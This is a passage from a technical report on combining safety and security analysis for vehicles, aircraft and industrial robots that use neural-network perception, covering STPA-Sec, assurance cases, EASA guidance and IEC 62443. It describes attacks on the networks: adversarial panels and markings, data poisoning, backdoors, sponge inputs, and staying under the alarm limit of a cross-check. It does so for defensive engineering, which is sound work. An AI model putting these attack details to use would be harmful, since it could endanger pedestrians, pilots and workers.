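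*STPA-Sec* adds deliberate causes to STPA, a hazard analysis that examines control instead of component failures. The team draws the control loops, asks when each command would be dangerous (for instance if it is missing, wrong, late or too short), and then looks for causes. In the braking example, the missing brake command could result from a panel, a planted backdoor or a blocked message. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), which applies the original method to fully automated vehicles, reports that STPA can identify hazards from unsafe interactions when no component has failed. STPA therefore suits the panel case better than any method that starts from broken parts. But the study also finds that STPA and HARA rest on different assumptions, so engineers cannot transfer results directly from one to the other.

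*Attack-fault trees* trace a hazard back to its causes, which can be component failures or attack steps. An AND gate requires all of its causes, and an OR gate requires only one. A *minimal cut set* is a smallest combination of causes that produces the hazard. Suppose a vehicle fails to brake only if its camera and radar both miss a pedestrian. Random failures make the camera miss one pedestrian in a million and the radar one in 100,000. If these failures are independent, the cut set containing both has a probability of 10⁻¹¹. If an attacker's panel at a crossing reliably defeats the camera, the cut set of the panel and a random radar failure has a probability of 10⁻⁵ there, a million times higher. A stolen update key would be a cut set with a single cause.

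The German research institute Fraunhofer IEM (2024) generates tests from such cut sets, using an emergency braking system as the example. The tests check whether every cause in a cut set is necessary for the hazard. If a smaller set produces the hazard, a safety or security mechanism is not working as intended. Ponsard, Massonet and Dallons also use automated braking in an example of joint engineering, where they attach an attack tree to a safety function.

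| Method | Input | Output | Main addition to separate analyses | Evidence on learned components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAHARA | HARA results and a list of threats | Security levels, and threats to pass to the safety team | A rule for which threats the safety team must see | The 2017 survey reports no tests |
| FMVEA | Components, their failures and vulnerabilities | Worksheet of causes, effects and ratings | Faults and attacks with the same effect appear together | The 2017 survey reports no tests |
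| STPA-Sec | Losses to avoid and a diagram of control loops | Dangerous commands, their causes and requirements | Hazards in which nothing has failed | A study of automated vehicles used STPA without the security extension |
| Attack-fault trees | A hazard, failures and attack steps | Cut sets, and probabilities where data exist | Combinations of faults and attacks | Worked examples with automated braking, not an adversarial test of a network |

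The evidence that these methods find more than separate analyses do is mostly logical argument and worked examples. A worked example can show that a method finds a particular combination, but the method's inventors usually know that combination in advance. A fairer test would give teams using different methods the same braking system, with conflicts deliberately planted in its design, and count the conflicts each team finds.

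Industrial use also seems limited. The German car industry association VDA (2025) describes 15 methods in its guide to risk analysis, including HARA, TARA and STPA, but none of the four joint methods. New proposals continue to appear, such as Piatek (2025), which combines hazards and threats in one weighted score and analyses a vehicle's functions instead of its electronic parts. Analysing functions would help with the panel, which does not attack any electronic part directly. The single score is more problematic, because a reader cannot tell whether a moderate value means a moderate fault risk or a negligible fault risk combined with an easy attack.

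None of the methods can discover an unknown weakness in a trained network. An analyst can enter "a panel hides the pedestrian" as a cause, but only tests on the detector can show whether this happens. The manufacturer therefore gets the most from a joint analysis by choosing the method that fits the question, such as STPA-Sec for finding dangerous commands or attack-fault trees for checking redundancy, and then testing the causes identified.

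### A safety claim that rests on a security assumption

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated context. BSI describes a common way to build one from claims, arguments and evidence, in which an assumption is a claim asserted without justification. According to BSI, a system that is not secure is not safe, so a *security-informed safety case* examines the assumptions that an attacker could make false.

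Part of the argument for the braking example could look like this:

- **Claim 1:** The vehicle brakes in time for any person in its path, under the stated operating conditions.
  - **Claim 1.1:** The detector performs well enough in ordinary traffic. Test drives provide the evidence.
  - **Claim 1.2:** It also performs well enough beside a panel of up to 1 m². Attack tests provide the evidence.
  - **Claim 1.3:** Nobody has planted a trigger that switches the detector off.
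    - **Claim 1.3.1:** The training data were not altered.
    - **Claim 1.3.2:** The pretrained backbone has no backdoor.

A conventional safety case might not state claim 1.3.1, since the test results for claim 1.1 would look the same whether or not it were true. "Not altered" is also too vague to check. It could mean that the stored files are intact, that nobody falsified the labels, or that the street looked normal on the day of recording, so the table splits the claim into narrower ones.

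| Narrower claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the images after recording | Hashes from the test vehicle match those of the training set | Somebody may have placed a trigger object on the test route |
| Nobody falsified the labels | Two companies labelled each image, and the supplier investigated every disagreement | A trick that deceives both companies would remain hidden |
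| The training run used these images and no others | Signed build provenance | An attacker may control the training system that signs it |
| Nobody changed the records afterwards | Access logs and keys that the training staff cannot use | A few administrators still have access |

The evidence supports only a weaker claim than 1.3.1, that we would probably have noticed most ways of altering the data. The assurance case should state this weaker claim and explain why the vehicle is still safe enough if that claim is wrong, for example because a radar channel that shares no data or software with the camera also detects pedestrians.

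BSI lists changes that security brings to a safety case, including threats to the independence of safety barriers, a shorter useful life for equipment as attackers improve, and doubts about the origin of the evidence. An attacker who can alter the training set may also be able to alter the test set, so the two sets should not depend on the same contractor or password.

### When somebody publishes a new attack

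Suppose researchers now publish a poisoning method for pedestrian images that relies on image shrinking, as the second lane-detection attack of Han and colleagues does. Both labelling companies worked with full-size images, so their agreement no longer supports the claim that the labels are correct. This weakens the supplier's assurance case even though its data have not changed.

The manufacturer and supplier could then proceed as follows:

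1. **Receive the report.** BSI recommends a documented process for reports of new attacks from outsiders, and membership of schemes that share threat information.
2. **Find the affected claims.** The published method undermines the second row of the table, and through it claims 1.3.1, 1.3 and 1. This is quick if the case records which evidence supports which claim, and slow if the argument is spread over hundreds of documents.
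3. **Rate the attack again.** A published method needs less time and expertise than before, so its feasibility rating probably rises.
4. **Decide about the vehicles on the road.** Someone with the authority to restrict the fleet has to judge whether the other channels are enough for now. BSI recommends preparing responses in advance and naming the people who can authorise them.
5. **Replace the lost evidence.** The supplier shrinks every stored image as the training program does and compares the result with the original. For 10 million images at 50 per second, this takes a little over two days.
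6. **Update the case.** If the check finds nothing, the supplier adds it as new evidence. If it finds poisoned images, the supplier removes them, retrains the network and repeats the tests.

A new attack on the finished detector affects claim 1.2 instead. The supplier then has to repeat the 300 test approaches with panels made by the new method, not just update the feasibility rating.

BSI recommends reviewing assurance cases every year, and more often when threats change quickly. For learned components, a published attack that matches the threat model should trigger an immediate review, since waiting for the annual review could leave a false claim in place for months. Zenzic (2022), a UK organisation for self-driving vehicles, observes that UN vehicle rules increasingly extend type approval into monitoring after sale.

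The recommendations above come from the 2018 edition of the code. BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026) is a revised edition that covers cyber, physical and combined security risks to safety.

### One case or two linked cases

ISO 26262 calls for a safety case and ISO/SAE 21434 for a cybersecurity case. A manufacturer can write them separately and link them, or combine them into one argument.

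Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, argue that safety and security are so closely connected that they can no longer feasibly be treated separately. Bloomfield and Bishop also helped to write PAS 11281, which recommends that a safety-related assurance case take security threats into account over the whole life of the product. A single case makes conflicts easier to see. For example, if the brakes reject unauthenticated commands, the case has to explain both why this is secure and why the vehicle still brakes after a repair. Gallina, Montecchi and colleagues, in *Multi-concern Dependability-centered Assurance via Qualitative and Quantitative Co-analysis*, note that claims covering both safety and security have become common, and that the evidence for them can combine separate and joint analyses.

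The reasons for keeping separate safety and cybersecurity cases are mostly practical. Security evidence can change every few weeks, and reopening the whole safety argument each time would be expensive. A cybersecurity case also covers theft and privacy, which have little to do with safety functions such as braking. A combined case would either expose confidential attack details to every safety assessor or hide parts of the argument from them. BSI observes that safety engineers usually share information about hazards openly, while security engineers often withhold information about vulnerabilities until a solution exists.

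Two linked cases are probably the better choice for a manufacturer that already has separate teams, as long as the links are specific. Claim 1.3.1 would have the same wording in both cases, appearing as a dependency in the safety case and as a claim with evidence in the cybersecurity case. If the cybersecurity case contains only the statement that "access to the training data is protected", it does not support Claim 1.3.1, because an annotator with legitimate access could still falsify the labels.

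Each link between the safety argument and the security evidence needs a named owner in each team and a list of events that reopen it, such as a published poisoning method, a change of labelling company or a stolen signing key. The safety team can then keep most of its argument unchanged when the security evidence changes. It must still see the result of the security review and any remaining doubts, even if it cannot see how the attack works.

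## Aviation: airworthiness security and machine learning

In civil aviation, an authority approves each aircraft design and expects the manufacturer to trace every attack to its effect on the flight, whereas carmakers largely work out for themselves how their safety and security teams fit together. DO-326A, published in Europe as ED-202A, defines the process, and DO-356A / ED-203A gives the methods. DO-355 / ED-204 covers aircraft in service.

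Machine learning is also entering the cockpit. The company Daedalean has developed a landing aid in which a neural network finds the runway in a camera image and a display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path.

### From an attack to a severity class

CS 25.1319, the European rule for large aeroplanes, requires the manufacturer to protect equipment, systems and networks from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that may harm safety. The manufacturer must also show that it has identified and assessed the risks and mitigated them where necessary (quoted in DMD Solutions, *Cybersecurity Requirements for Airborne Systems*).

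The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains one way to comply in AMC 20-42, which it introduced with EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 18* (2020). Manufacturers may choose another way if EASA accepts it. AMC 20-42 recognises the three pairs of documents above and sets out a risk assessment, which for the landing aid would run as follows:

1. The manufacturer describes the security environment, including its assumptions about outsiders, such as who can get onto an aerodrome.
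2. It lists the assets, for instance the camera image, the network's weights and the position shown to the pilot.
3. It identifies the attack paths.
4. It assesses what each attack would do to the flight.
5. It rates the level of threat, taking existing protection into account.
6. It combines the severity with the difficulty of the attack and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds security measures, tests them and repeats the step.

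The fourth step produces a *threat condition*, the security counterpart of a failure condition. Both describe an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and are classed as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. In a safety assessment, the class also sets a probability limit. For large aeroplanes, a hazardous failure condition may occur at most about once in 10 million flight hours. A threat condition has no such limit, and its assessment uses the difficulty of the attack instead of a frequency, as in a TARA.

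Each security measure can have a security assurance level (SAL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check it. The automotive CAL applies to a cybersecurity goal rather than to the measure that reduces the risk.

Safety engineers supply the security assessment with the possible failure conditions and their classes. Security engineers return the attacks that could cause those conditions and propose measures against them. The safety engineers then have to assess these measures as new parts that can fail. For example, a filter that blocks forged position data might also block genuine data during a landing.

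EASA expects analysis, robustness tests, inspections and reviews to verify the measures and, "when necessary", tests from the perspective of a potential adversary. Learned components will nearly always need these adversarial tests.

### Does a painted marking count as electronic interaction?

The airworthiness security process depends on how engineers define *intentional unauthorised electronic interaction*. For example, if somebody paints a pattern beside a runway and the landing aid then misjudges where the runway is, the definition determines whether airworthiness security covers the attack.

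The scope of the original ED-202, as reproduced in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, covers human actions that affect the aircraft through unauthorised access to, or use or modification of, electronic information or electronic system interfaces. It excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. Under this definition, a security engineer could exclude an attack that uses paint to mislead a machine learning model.

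The definition of intentional unauthorised electronic interaction in RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018) refers to "information and/or aircraft system interfaces" and includes the consequences of forged data. The camera is an interface of the aircraft, and a pattern painted to produce a false image arguably forges its data. EASA's guidance on security in aviation organisations suggests that such a pattern falls outside the term, because it defines the term as a deliberate act of engaging in electronic activities or communications without proper authorisation, and painting is not an electronic activity.

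Spoofing is a much clearer case. If the landing aid uses false GPS signals sent by an attacker, the attacker has forged data and sent it through an aircraft interface. Jamming only drowns out the genuine signal, so it falls outside the original definition, but the safety assessment has to cover a loss of GPS anyway.

The word "unauthorised" does not settle the case of the marking either. Training slides from EU-LAC APP's *Cybersecurity in Aviation and ATM insights COCESNA ACCSA* note that the word does not mean "unlawful". Someone could lawfully rent a field under the approach path and lay out a pattern there.

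The manufacturer would do best to treat the camera as an interface and the marking as an attack. Otherwise the two assessments can both miss the marking, just as assessments under ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 can both miss an adversarial panel.

### EASA's security objectives for machine learning

In 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. At Level 1 the AI assists a human, and at Level 2 it works in a team with one. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives and not as definitive guidance. Three objectives concern information security:

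- **IS-01:** For each AI-based system and its data sets, the applicant identifies the information security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning.
- **IS-02:** The applicant documents how it will mitigate these risks.
- **IS-03:** The applicant verifies that the security controls reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

For IS-01, EASA expects applicants to consider evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker queries the model to learn how it behaves and prepare a more damaging attack. The assessment therefore covers adversarial inputs without relying on the disputed definition. But EASA describes evasion as a search for small perturbations with a large effect on the output. This description fits norm-bounded attacks better than markings, so the applicant should also state a patch threat model.

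Depending on the objective and the SAL, the applicant has to satisfy the objective, satisfy it with independence, or negotiate what is needed with the authority.

EASA's example of evidence for IS-03 is weak. EASA suggests that STRIP, a method for detecting backdoors, could verify robustness against poisoning before a model enters service. STRIP overlays other images on an input and checks whether the network's output stays the same, which tends to happen when the input contains a backdoor trigger. Before service, however, the tester normally has no image that contains the trigger. STRIP was also designed for classifiers, whereas a landing aid has to locate the corners of a runway.

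EASA acknowledges that no commonly recognised protection measure has proved effective in all cases. It expects the protection of a learned component to degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology, and concludes that such systems should fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks.

According to the paper, an applicant that cannot fully explain a network or fully meet the objectives for its training may add a monitor and a conventional backup to cover the remaining risk. EASA does not let the applicant use this option to make up for gaps in the safety assessment or the security objectives. In the braking example, the manufacturer could keep a detector with a backbone of unknown origin by giving the detector no safety credit. An aviation applicant could use a second channel as a security measure, but would still have to identify the threats to the first channel and verify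 that the second controls them.

### The landing aid, step by step

EASA applies parts of its guidance to Daedalean's visual landing aid. The system is designed for private flying on hard runways in daylight and good visibility, and its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. Conventional software prepares the image, and a neural network finds the runway and its geometry in images of 512 × 512 pixels. Further software calculates the aircraft's position, smooths it over time and shows the deviation from the approach path. The system disables its output when an image is unlike the training data or the uncertainty is high.

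The table applies the security process to a marking beside the runway. The severity comes from EASA's example, and the rest is illustrative.

| Step | Landing aid |
|---|---|
| Threat condition | The display shows the aircraft on the centreline while it is heading for the runway edge, and gives no warning |
| Severity | Up to hazardous if the system only informs the pilot; possibly worse if it steers the autopilot |
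| Attack path | The attacker copies the network, computes a pattern that shifts the detected corners, and paints or erects it near the runway |
| Measure | The system compares the camera's position estimate with GPS and a runway map, and disables the guidance if they disagree |
| Evidence | Attacks on the network designed to stay below the alarm limit, followed by flight tests with the strongest patterns |

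The painted version of the attack is difficult to carry out. On a typical 3° approach, flat paint looks about 19 times shorter than it is, so a pattern 3 m wide has to be 57 m long to look square. The attacker also has to paint it unnoticed on an aerodrome. An upright panel beyond the fence avoids both problems, so the difficulty rating should account for panels as well as paint.

The runway's width determines how much disagreement with GPS the system can tolerate. Suppose the limit is 10 m and the aircraft's main wheels are 3 m apart. An attacker who stays just under the limit can move the aircraft about 10 m sideways, which puts the outer wheel about 11.5 m from the centreline. That is 3.5 m inside the edge of a 30 m wide runway, but 2.5 m off the side of an 18 m wide one. The limit for the narrower runway would have to be below 7.5 m, and lower still to allow for GPS error or an attacker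 who also spoofs GPS.

The system can also compare the detected shape of the runway with its known length and width. This may reveal a pattern that shifts only two of the four corners, because the shift distorts the rectangle. To avoid detection, the attacker has to move all four corners consistently, which is probably harder with a single marking.

EASA's own example covers a narrower set of threats. Its security part discusses how Daedalean stores the data on its own infrastructure with cryptographic checksums and how it handles the risks of training in the cloud. For cloud training, the company relies on data integrity and on verification that depends on the output of training, not the process. That verification would find accidental training errors but not a backdoor. The example does not discuss evasion, although EASA says its use cases need not be complete.

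### Evidence from bounds and tests

Applicants also have to give a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may perform in service than in development. One classical bound that EASA quotes is

*G* < √((*d* · log(2*N*/*d*) + log(1/*δ*)) / *N*),

where *G* is the gap between the two error rates, *N* the number of training images, *d* the VC dimension, a measure of how complex a pattern the network can fit, and *δ* the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With a million images, *d* = 10,000 and *δ* = 1%, the error rate in service could be up to 23 points higher than in training. With *d* = 1,000,000 the margin grows to 83 points. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

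A separate test set gives a bound on the network's true error rate that does not depend on the network's complexity. For 100,000 independent images, a standard formula puts the true error rate within about 0.5 percentage points of the measured one, with 99% confidence. But images from the same landing are not independent. A final approach of 5 km at 35 m/s lasts about 143 seconds, so at ten images per second, 100,000 images come from only 70 approaches. If each approach counts as one sample, the margin is about 19 points.

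Neither calculation covers attacks, because both assume that the images in service come from the same source as those in development.

EASA asks for "adversarial" test cases under a different objective, LM-13, which concerns robustness in adverse conditions. It means cases that do not follow from the requirements but may affect the expected behaviour. This category is broader than adversarial inputs and could include an odd shadow. EASA suggests that developers could use formal methods to search for harmful inputs as an adversary would, then retrain the network on the inputs they find. It notes that such methods still cover only the area around individual inputs.

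The objective applies to the trained network. IMP-10, the corresponding objective for the converted network that runs in the aircraft, lists unusual weather and out-of-distribution inputs but no adversarial cases. A further objective requires the applicant to verify that conversion has not harmed the network's defined properties, but this covers robustness to attack only if the applicant includes it among those properties. The applicant should repeat the attacks on the converted network because some backdoors appear only after rounding.

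The landing-aid example reports no attack success rate. For robustness, it refers to saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the output, and to an analysis of how network errors affect the calculated position. Saliency maps can reveal that the network relies on objects next to the runway, but they do not measure how far an attacker's pattern could move the runway corners the network predicts. Success rates from road vehicles cannot be used instead, because published attacks on traffic signs mostly failed when Wang and colleagues tried them on other systems.

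### Rules for organisations

The aircraft rules do not directly control who can alter a training set, which the EU addresses through two regulations known together as Part-IS. According to EASA, Regulation 2022/1645 applied from 16 October 2025 and Regulation 2023/203 from 22 February 2026. Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* explains that the regulations require a structured information security management system and cover organisations such as air operators, maintenance companies and air navigation service providers.

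For machine learning, EASA expects organisations to assess security risks continuously through design, production and operation. It names unauthorised changes to the training, validation and test data as one threat. Another is the sponge example, an input designed to make a model run much longer than usual. At the speed assumed above, a landing aid that takes two seconds per image instead of a tenth of a second would show the pilot where the aircraft was 70 m back.

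EASA's guidance on Part-IS also describes a functional chain, in which each organisation passes the risks it cannot address to its immediate partners downstream. If the network's developer discovers a break-in to its labelling system, it tells the avionics manufacturer, which tells the aircraft manufacturer. The chain works even when no organisation sees all of it. If a labelling contractor is not an approved aviation organisation, the developer would have to impose the duty to report by contract, as a carmaker's supplier does.

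Under AMC 20-42, manufacturers also have a duty after approval to assess threats that earlier assessments did not foresee and to notify the operators and the authority if a threat is unacceptable. A newly published attack on runway detection would be such a threat if it worked on the landing aid.

### New rules and standards

The Concept Paper is a step towards binding rules. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, to 10 November 2025. The proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. The proposal covers AI assistance and human-AI teaming, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, and a second was to follow in 2026 to introduce the framework into individual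 areas of aviation.

The wording of the security objectives may still change. In its November 2025 slides, EASA kept some of the 2024 ethics objectives unchanged and moved parts of others. It has also proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August 2026. An applicant can use IS-01 to IS-03 for planning, but should agree on the exact evidence with the authority.

Much of the technical detail will come from industry standards. A joint SAE and EUROCAE group on machine learning in aviation is writing ARP6983 / ED-324, and a joint RTCA and EUROCAE group works on airworthiness security. In 2024, EASA described both groups' work as input for its own guidance. Attacks on learned components concern both groups, so a manufacturer should check that either a machine learning standard or a security standard covers tests for attacks such as a painted marking.

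In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule in August 2024 to protect the equipment, systems and networks of transport aeroplanes, engines and propellers from unauthorised electronic interactions. Until then, it had set such requirements through special conditions for individual projects. The proposal uses the same central term, so the same question about markings arises. For smaller aeroplanes, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* covers threat identification, security measures, risk assessment and documentation. This standard suits a landing aid for private flying better than the airliner rules do.

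### Where road vehicles and aircraft get different answers

The aviation security process covers only matters that affect safety, according to the scope of ED-203 quoted by GlobalSpec. The automotive threat analysis also rates financial, operational and privacy damage, so theft of the network's weights could receive a high rating for its commercial value alone. In aviation, the theft matters only as preparation for an attack on the aircraft.

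Rare situations that an attacker can create are less of a problem in aviation than in road vehicles, because aviation's severity classes describe effects and have no exposure factor. An attack and an accident with the same outcome therefore start from the same class. In the motorway example, low exposure reduced the hazard of hitting a pedestrian to ASIL A, although an attacker could easily stage the event.

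Aviation's severity classes take into account how well the crew can cope, whereas the automotive impact rating leaves out controllability. If a safety team assumes that an attentive pilot will notice wrong guidance on a clear day, it may rate the condition as major instead of hazardous, and the security team then works from the lower class. But an attacker can wait for low sun or choose an aerodrome the pilot does not know. The manufacturer should therefore rate the threat condition for the worst circumstances that the operating limits allow.

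ISO/SAE 21434 sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so the manufacturer decides. In aviation, the criteria depend on the type of aircraft, and the authority has to agree. EASA notes that a threat with a major effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter.

A forced alarm does much less harm in the landing aid than in the level 4 vehicle. If a strange pattern placed by an attacker makes the system switch itself off, the pilot can land by looking out of the window, because the system's operating limits require good visibility, or climb away and try again. The manufacturer can therefore set a strict alarm threshold and accept more false alarms. Without a pilot able to take over, an aircraft that landed itself would be as vulnerable to forced alarms as the level 4 vehicle, and it would go beyond the assistance and teaming that EASA's Concept Paper and 2025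 proposal cover.

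## Industrial automation: IEC 62443 and IEC TR 63069

Few factories have an authority that approves each machine design, as EASA does for aircraft. The machine builder, the integrator who assembles the production line and the plant's owner share the safety and security work, using IEC 61508 and its sector standards for safety and the IEC 62443 series for security. IEC TR 63069, a technical report, gives guidance on applying the two together.

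A welding robot might work in a fenced cell with one open side. A camera covers the opening, a neural network checks the images for people, and a safety relay cuts power to the robot's drives when the network detects a person. Stopping the robot is a safety function, and designers often require SIL 2 for it.

*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes how an intruder can undermine safety by creating a hazard, making a hazard more frequent than the safety analysis assumed, or disabling a safety function. In the robot cell, an intruder could start the robot while a technician is inside, force so many emergency stops that the brakes wear out early, or switch off the person detector.

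### Zones, conduits and security levels

Under IEC 62443, the integrator divides the control system into *zones*, which are groups of equipment with the same security requirements. Data may pass between zones only through *conduits*, the communication channels the integrator has identified and protected. The table shows one possible division of the robot cell, with illustrative security levels.

| Zone | Contents | Target level | Traffic across the boundary |
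|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Camera, computer that runs the network, safety relay | SL 3 | Sends out images and status; accepts a new model only while the robot is switched off |
| Cell control | Robot controller, operator panel | SL 2 | Receives status from the safety zone |
| Training | Training server, stored images, test computer | SL 2 | Receives images; releases tested models for installation |
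| Outside the plant | Vendor's update server, labelling company | Set by others | Reaches only the training zone |

A security level (SL) describes the attacker whom the zone should withstand:

- SL 1 covers casual or accidental violations.
- SL 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation.
- SL 3 covers sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and motivation, by people who know industrial control systems.
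- SL 4 covers the same skills with extensive resources and high motivation.

IEC 62443 applies this scale in three ways. The *target* level is what the risk assessment calls for, the *capability* level is what a product can provide when correctly configured, and the *achieved* level is what the installed zone actually provides. If the safety zone has a target of SL 3 but the camera's login only supports SL 2, the integrator can make up the difference by locking the camera's network port in a cabinet and blocking all other devices on that cable. If a technician later leaves the cabinet open, the achieved level falls, but the target and capability levels stay the same.

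Levels can differ between the seven foundational requirements, so the full description of a zone is a list of seven numbers.

| Foundational requirement | What it protects in the robot cell |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | Only known people and devices can connect to the detector's computer |
| Use control | A technician who may read the logs cannot replace the model |
| System integrity | The computer rejects a model file without a valid signature |
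| Data confidentiality | An outsider cannot copy the weights or the images of workers |
| Restricted data flow | The training server cannot open a connection to the safety zone |
| Timely response to events | Staff learn of repeated failed logins while they can still act |
| Resource availability | A flood of network traffic does not delay the stop signal |

The security measures must not obstruct the safety function. IEC 62443-4-2, the part on components, has a constraint called "support of essential functions". A draft European amendment, ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), would modify it. In the cell, an expired certificate may lock a technician out of the settings, but it must not prevent the relay from cutting the power.

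### Why a security level is not a safety integrity level

A security level (SL) cannot be converted directly into a safety integrity level (SIL), although both scales run from 1 to 4. For a safety function in frequent use, SIL 2 allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. SL 2 has no such rate, and to derive one the integrator would need to know how often attacks occur and how often they succeed. With one attempt a year, a success rate of about 1 in 114 would be enough for attacks alone to use up the whole SIL 2 allowance. Nobody can demonstrate that the rate is below that figure, and both the success rate and the number of attempts can jump once an attacker finds a working method.

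Hunter (2019), in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*, gives similar reasons. Hunter belongs to the working group that drafted IEC TR 63069 but writes in a personal capacity. Engineers do not know all of a system's vulnerabilities or how skilled a determined attacker is, and new vulnerabilities appear after the risk assessment. Hunter argues that if engineers cannot establish the probability that an element fails dangerously, they should assume that it fails and rely on other elements. Attackers do reach equipment of this kind, and Hunter cites a cyberattack involving an emergency shutdown system in Saudi Arabia. A code of practice from the IET, an engineering institution, lists quantitative versus qualitative assessment of likelihood among the difficulties between safety and cybersecurity.

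A security measure can weaken the case for a SIL. Industrial safety protocols detect transmission errors with checksums, and designers calculate how many errors go undetected by assuming that each bit flips independently. Some encryption methods break this assumption by turning a single flipped bit into a block of random data. *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) therefore warns that, with such encryption, the risk reduction needed for a given SIL may no longer be guaranteed. It also notes that some security algorithms preserve the assumed error pattern, so designers can avoid the problem by choosing one of them.

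### Malevolent action in IEC 61508

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, requires the team to determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action" (part 1, clause 7.4.2.3). If the team finds that a security threat is reasonably foreseeable, it *should* carry out a security threats analysis, and it *should* then analyse vulnerabilities to specify security requirements (clause 7.5.2.2). Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so only considering the attack is binding. IEC 61511, the standard for the process industry, is stricter and requires a security risk assessment of the safety system.

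*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* argues that these clauses do not adequately address weaknesses that investigators have found in nuclear plants. For example, staff charged phones from control-room computers, and a contractor loaded malware during remote maintenance.

The third edition keeps this division. According to IEC (2026), its security requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis, and users should turn to IEC 62443 for the rest. An earlier draft scope, published as BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, also said that measures were essential in all relevant life-cycle phases once an assessment identifies a foreseeable cyber risk. IEC's later summary does not include that sentence. *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a message to the system safety mailing list about an earlier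 draft, predicted that many people would be unhappy because cybersecurity was "essentially completely left out".

The third edition is not yet in force. IEC's catalogue lists it as in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### The security environment in IEC TR 63069

IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), defines a *security environment* as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". For the robot cell, it consists of the locks, login rules, signed updates and conduit filters that protect the stop function. A security environment can extend over several zones, and the draft text explicitly distinguished the terms "security environment" and "zone".

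The report has three guiding principles:

1. *Protection of safety implementations.* Countermeasures should protect safety functions from threats, and the safety team should evaluate those functions on the assumption that the countermeasures work.
2. *Protection of security implementations.* Hunter takes this to mean that safety functions should not open a way around the countermeasures. An attacker might use an emergency password, for example, or exploit a weakness that the operator has left unpatched to keep the safety system stable.
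3. *Compatibility of implementations.* In Hunter's reading, countermeasures should not impair safety functions. A faulty security update might block the function, or an expired certificate might shut staff out during an emergency.

The second half of the first principle has drawn the most criticism. In *IEC TR 63069*, a message written shortly before the report was published, Ladkin (2019) objects that safety engineers may assume security only if somebody has checked that the countermeasures are complete, and that the report doesn't call for such a check. Ladkin prefers ETSI's definition, which ties the security environment to an explicit list of threats, so safety engineers can see which threats are left out. *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis* (Ladkin, 2020) calls the report's notion of a security environment "overly-strong" and its risk analysis incomplete.

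Hunter concedes that the group could have phrased the sentence better but defends its purpose. If an attacker could overwrite the software of a railway interlocking, any analysis of its safety functions would be meaningless, so the safety team has to start from a protected system. This argument is convincing for attacks through the network. In the robot cell, however, the camera's input also includes whatever people wear and carry in front of it. Ladkin's list of threats would be more useful there, because the safety team would learn from it that no countermeasure stops a deceptive pattern.

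The OPC Foundation, an industry body, publishes a safety protocol that also assumes a suitable security environment. The protocol contains no security requirements and leaves the threat analysis to whoever builds the final application. An integrator who buys the camera, the network and the protocol from three companies may find that each has assumed somebody else will deal with attackers.

Ladkin also objected before publication that no standard specified where engineers should compare safety and security requirements and resolve contradictions. The published report has a subclause on trade-off analysis, as part of a risk assessment above the separate safety and security assessments. Because it is a technical report, an integrator can skip this step without breaching a requirement.

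### Machinery: IEC TS 63074

IEC TS 63074, *Safety of machinery* (2023), applies IEC 62443 to the safety-related control systems of machines. It replaced a 2019 technical report and describes how each of the seven foundational requirements could affect a safety control system. A new clause on protection against corruption, a term the EU Machinery Regulation also uses, covers measures for remote access, portable devices and wireless links.

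The specification concentrates on deliberate malicious actions but excludes intentional hardware changes, such as rewiring, and foreseeable misuse by physically bypassing the safety system. These exclusions do not clearly cover a worker who wears the crafted garment, because the worker has not touched the control system. But the listed measures against corruption concern access to the electronics, so they would not stop the worker.

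The wearer may not intend harm. If staff find that a certain printed vest keeps the robot running while they fetch a part, some will wear it to save time. A safety team would call this reasonably foreseeable misuse, which IEC 61508 requires it to consider, so the team should include deceptive clothing in the hazard analysis whether or not the security team lists it as an attack.

### What zoning does not reach

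Suppose the safety zone achieves SL 4 on all seven requirements. An attacker can still affect the detector by at least three routes.

The detector receives its input as light, which does not pass through a conduit, so an attack on that input can bypass even a zone built to resist the strongest attackers. Wearing a jacket with a published adversarial pattern takes no skills, resources or login, and the feasibility scales would rate this attack as easy. In the PBCAT experiments described earlier, adversarial clothing patterns cut an undefended detector's score to almost zero, and adversarial training against small pixel changes restored only part of it. Those tests used photographs of people, so the integrator would have to repeat them with the cell's camera, lighting and workwear.

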